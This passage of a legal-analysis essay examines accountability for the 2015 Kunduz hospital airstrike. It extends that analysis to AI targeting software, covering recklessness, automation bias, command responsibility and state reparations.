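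U.S. Forces-Afghanistan called the crew's trust in the ground commander's assessment "unreasonable reliance" because it contradicted what they could see. The building was brightly lit and the people around it were behaving normally. The crew also had time to check, because the Afghan convoy they were protecting was 9 kilometres from its objective and not under attack, and the gunship had recently refuelled.

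The ground force had fought for almost four days with little rest, in an operation that commanders had approved for 24 hours. The air controller had no previous mission experience. The investigators treated these facts as risks that headquarters should have managed. None of the 41 risk assessments they checked from the responsible air command rated a mission as high risk, and the assessment for that night's flight rated it as low risk. Fatigue may partly excuse a person who misses something, but it increases the duties of a rested superior.

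According to CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region, the investigation identified 16 people for possible discipline, including a general. Commanders removed some from their posts and reprimanded, counselled or retrained others. Eckel (2016) reports in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* that none faced a court martial. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that senior commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed.

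CENTCOM accepted that some of those involved had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict. It said this was not a war crime because the label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". MSF's president, Meinie Nicolai, told reporters it was "incomprehensible" that nobody had called off the attack, according to Courthouse News. The Pentagon refused calls for an independent inquiry.

The public summary also doesn't fit well with the investigators' conclusion that the ground commander "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by using his authority to act in self-defence to order preparatory fire. They called his account implausible. The violation they described is more serious than an honest mix-up between two buildings, though it doesn't show that he meant to harm civilians.

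### The reasonable commander

Lawyers test a decision in war by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. This rule against hindsight goes back to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed Soviet troops were pursuing him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the situation as it appeared to him could have justified the decision.

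The test does not excuse a commander who failed to check available information. In the Galić case, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". At Kunduz, that information included the no-strike database, even though nobody in the aircraft had opened it.

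*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* says the test leaves commanders "a significant margin of appreciation". Software makes it harder to tell where that margin ends. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries that officers will treat proportionality as a calculation. Some forces require a more senior officer to approve a strike if the expected number of civilian deaths is above a cut-off. A strike below the cut-off can still be disproportionate, because proportionality also depends on the importance of the target.

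Armed forces have also said little about how a reasonable commander should treat a machine's recommendation. An officer writing for The Cove imagines an ally's software producing a targeting proposal with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal adviser. The officer found no published Australian standard for handling such a decision, and suggests that the adviser first ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. If careful forces adopt this routine, others will find it harder to argue that skipping it is reasonable.

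### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

The same mistake can have different consequences under IHL and criminal law. Just Security's *What the Kunduz Report Gets Right (and Wrong)* points out that IHL requires attackers to act reasonably as well as in good faith. Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2023) explains that at the International Criminal Court (ICC), an honest mistake about the facts can prevent a conviction even if it was unreasonable. If the belief was very unreasonable, however, a court may infer that the person did not honestly hold it.

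The outcome of a prosecution for attacking civilians therefore depends on the attacker's state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element:

| State of mind | Example: an officer approves a strike on a school | Enough for the war crime of attacking civilians? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | She knows that it is a school in use | Yes |
| Recklessness | She suspects that the file is out of date but doesn't check | Yes at the ICTY; probably not at the ICC |
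| Negligence | It never occurs to her to check, though it should have | No, though some national laws punish it as a lesser offence |
| Reasonable mistake | She checks properly, but the evidence is misleading | No, and the attack probably did not break IHL either |

The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires intent and knowledge. For the crime of attacking civilians, the accused must have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Coco notes that ICC judges have accepted an indiscriminate attack as evidence of that intent, but the accused must at least have known that civilians were present. The ICTY applied a broader test, in which "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly.

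Alex Whiting, a former ICC prosecutor, writes in Just Security's *Recklessness, War Crimes, and the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* that states chose to leave recklessness out of the Rome Statute in 1998, and that several have since copied the statute into their own law. The other Just Security article replies that Article 10 of the statute expressly leaves the rest of international law as it was, and that the ICTY's rulings came later. Cox (2020), a retired US Army lawyer, argues in *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* that the attack was not a war crime and that recklessness should not count. An ICRC legal summary quoted by Good Morning America takes a middle position: "Except in cases of recklessness, targeting errors are not war crimes". According to the summary, failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime either.

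Lawyers also disagree about the word "intentionally". Jens Ohlin, in Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), notes that lawyers trained in continental Europe may read it to include some kinds of risk-taking. He feared that this broad reading would merge the crime of attacking civilians with the separate crime of launching a disproportionate attack. Commanders often know that a lawful strike may kill bystanders, and that knowledge alone cannot mean that they intended to attack civilians. Opinio Juris' *Thoughts on Jens's Post about the Kunduz Attack* (2016) doubts that the two crimes would necessarily merge. One way to keep them separate is to distinguish an attacker who fires without caring whether the target itself is civilian from one who has verified the target and accepts some risk to people nearby.

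CENTCOM's reason for ruling out a war crime was therefore too simple, because it did not address recklessness. That doesn't mean anyone would have been convicted. Whiting describes the clearest case of recklessness as a commander who had time to reflect but did not care whether the target was civilian. The gunship's crew had time, and one of them complained that the controller was "very vague", so they knew there was some doubt. But they also kept asking for clarification, which people who don't care rarely do. The argument is stronger against the ground commander, who had the nine people declared hostile without asking what they were doing.

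US military law also covers manslaughter through culpable negligence, and Just Security complains that the Army never explained why it brought no such charge. The ICC is unlikely to settle the matter. It has jurisdiction over crimes in Afghanistan, but in 2021 its prosecutor gave priority to alleged crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State over those by US forces.

Automation bias makes a conviction even less likely. Coco explains that an officer who trusts a machine completely may be unaware that it might be wrong, and so may not have acted intentionally or recklessly. An officer who says "this looks odd" and then approves the strike is more exposed to prosecution than a colleague who notices nothing. This gives people a reason to keep their doubts to themselves instead of providing the forceful backup that the crew of the Gettysburg needed.

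### What makes a superior liable

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish what their subordinates do. The two main treaty provisions differ in several respects:

| | Article 86(2), Additional Protocol I | Article 28(a), Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| What the subordinate did | Committed a breach of the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol | Committed a crime that the ICC can try |
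| What the superior knew | Knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion | Knew or should have known |
| What the superior failed to do | Take all feasible measures to prevent or repress the breach | Take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or report it for investigation |
| Result | Penal or disciplinary responsibility | Criminal responsibility |

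Under Article 28, the commander must also have had effective control over the forces involved, and the crimes must have resulted from a failure to exercise that control properly.

The ICTY's appeals judges explained in the Čelebići case that a superior does not need specific information about a coming crime. Learning that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission, can be enough. A report that reviewers accept most of the wrong recommendations they see is arguably a similar warning, though it concerns carelessness rather than cruelty.

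The requirement for an underlying crime is harder to meet. If a reviewer approves an attack on civilians because she trusts the software, she probably lacks the mental element, so there may be no crime for her commander to be liable for under Article 28. Article 86(2) refers to a "breach", which is broader and could cover an unlawful failure to verify a target. But if the breach is not a crime, the commander's responsibility would most naturally be disciplinary.

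In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that courts close this gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that a commander could be liable for failing to control them. They would also extend the role of commander to developers, procurement officers and others in the chain, and make people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely.

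The proposal about accessories seems more workable because it concerns what a person knew and did. A subordinate, in the usual legal sense, is a person who can understand an order and whom a superior can punish. Software is more like equipment, and developers may have no authority over how an army uses it. Coco finds no support in case law for command responsibility over machines.

### A commander who knows about the 20 seconds

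Suppose a commander gives her staff 20 seconds to review each target, the time one Israeli officer described. Her software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are civilian. She knows from an exercise that reviewers accept 40 of 50 wrong proposals when they have 20 seconds for each, but only 10 when they have five minutes. Twenty reviewers can finish the list in 17 minutes at the faster pace, or in four hours and ten minutes at the slower one. She keeps the 20-second limit, although none of the targets is urgent.

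The attacks on those civilians almost certainly break IHL. Less than four extra hours would have prevented 30 of the 40 wrong approvals, so better verification was feasible. The commander cannot use the short deadline as an excuse, because she set it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) likewise says that deliberately shortening the time for verification cannot excuse a failure to take precautions.

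The commander's liability under Article 28 depends first on whether her reviewers committed a crime. If she told them about the exercise and they carried on, they knew about the risk, and a court that accepts recklessness could find that they did. She also knew about the risk and could have stopped them. If she kept the results from them, they may have committed no crime, which would weaken the case against her under Article 28, even though the rule is meant to make commanders supervise their staff.

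A prosecutor could avoid this problem by charging the commander with committing the crime herself. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that person is not criminally responsible. The commander had information the reviewers lacked, and she knew that some civilians would be attacked. At 40 wrong approvals per 1,000 proposals, the chance of at least one wrong approval in the first 100 is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent.

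Her lawyers would answer that she wanted to attack fighters and did not know which proposals were wrong. They could add that every commander in a long war knows some strikes will hit civilians by mistake, and that this knowledge cannot make fighting a war a crime. That defence would probably succeed at the ICC, but it is much weaker against a charge of recklessness, because she had measured the risk and knew of an easy way to reduce it.

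The facts could easily be less clear. If the targets were rocket launchers about to fire, a four-hour delay might lead to deaths on her own side. If a superior had set the quota and refused her more staff, she might have done all she could by reporting the results and asking for a slower pace. That superior would then be the one with both the knowledge and the power to act.

### Relying on a tested system

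Relying on targeting software is not always unreasonable, even though automation bias is now well documented. However, both the latest US targeting doctrine and the December draft of the Geneva text warned about this bias, so few commanders could claim that they had not been warned.

One argument against a legal rule that treats every use of a fallible tool as negligent is that it would push officers back to methods that may be worse. Commanders cannot check everything themselves. They rely on maps, radars and analysts, all of which are sometimes wrong, and a system that performed well in serious tests may deserve more trust than a tired analyst. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* describes, but questions, the expectation that decision-support systems will outperform people on more and more tasks.

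The reply has merit, but how much depends on what the tests covered. In the example, a test of the software alone would show that 95 per cent of its proposals were correct. It would not measure whether reviewers catch the other 5 per cent, which is the safeguard the commander is relying on. Reliance is easier to defend if the force has tested the software and its reviewers together, at the pace and in the kind of environment expected in operations.

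Relying on information also stops being reasonable once someone has specific evidence that it is wrong. The investigators applied this standard at Kunduz, where the crew could see that the ground commander's description did not match the scene below. An officer is in the same position if software labels a building a barracks but her recent photograph shows a playground. According to an article in JUSTICE, Israeli commanders must start from the underlying sensor data, the dates of images and the intercepted communications, and then add their own judgement. An officer who did that could defend her reliance on the software well, but these checks would take more than 20 seconds.

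### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby human who had little control over the system. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed both her inattention and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, including its failure to address their automation complacency. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

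Kunduz fits the pattern only partly, since a general was among those disciplined. But General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, rejected several of the investigators' general findings as "unrelated to the proximate cause" of the strike. The published report redacts those findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether he was right. He did approve findings about staffing and poor risk management. Investigators who look only for the proximate cause will tend to stop at the people who fired or gave the order, because decisions about staffing and software come much earlier.

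Coco suggests that lawmakers consider punishing negligence in the use of these weapons, or even imposing liability without fault, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. He also suggests requiring operators to explain in full why they approved a machine's choice. Liability without fault would affect operators most, since their names are on the approvals. A negligence standard is fairer if courts ask what a reasonable person could have done in the same position. A court might then acquit an operator who had 20 seconds and one screen, but convict the officer who set that time limit.

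### When the state must answer

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party that violates the treaty liable to pay compensation "if the case demands", and the ICRC considers full reparation a duty under customary law. An individual's state of mind has to be proved only if the rule that the state broke requires it. A state could therefore be responsible for the Kunduz strike even if no one involved committed a crime.

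Victims still have trouble enforcing this. Reparation claims usually pass between governments, and in this case Afghanistan's own forces had helped to supply the target. Foreign states are generally immune from suits in national courts over acts of war. The United States made what it called condolence payments of $3,000 to each wounded person and $6,000 for each death, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack*. It also approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. When it settled Iran's case over the Vincennes in 1996, it agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, or $150,000 to $300,000 per victim, without admitting liability.

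The law also leaves a gap when an attack kills civilians through a reasonable mistake, because there is probably no breach and so the state owes nothing. In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons without proof of fault. Victims would receive compensation even if nobody could explain why the software failed, and the cost would fall on the institution that buys the weapons, trains the crews and sets the pace of operations.

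Rich states might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, and few governments would volunteer for such a scheme. Money is also no substitute for prosecuting someone who acted recklessly. But even modest payments could change staffing decisions if states knew they would have to make them. In the 20-second review example, the slower pace would take about 78 more hours of staff time and prevent 30 wrongful attacks. If each of those attacks went ahead and killed one person, the state would owe $180,000 at the Kunduz rate, far more than the reviewers' pay for the extra hours.
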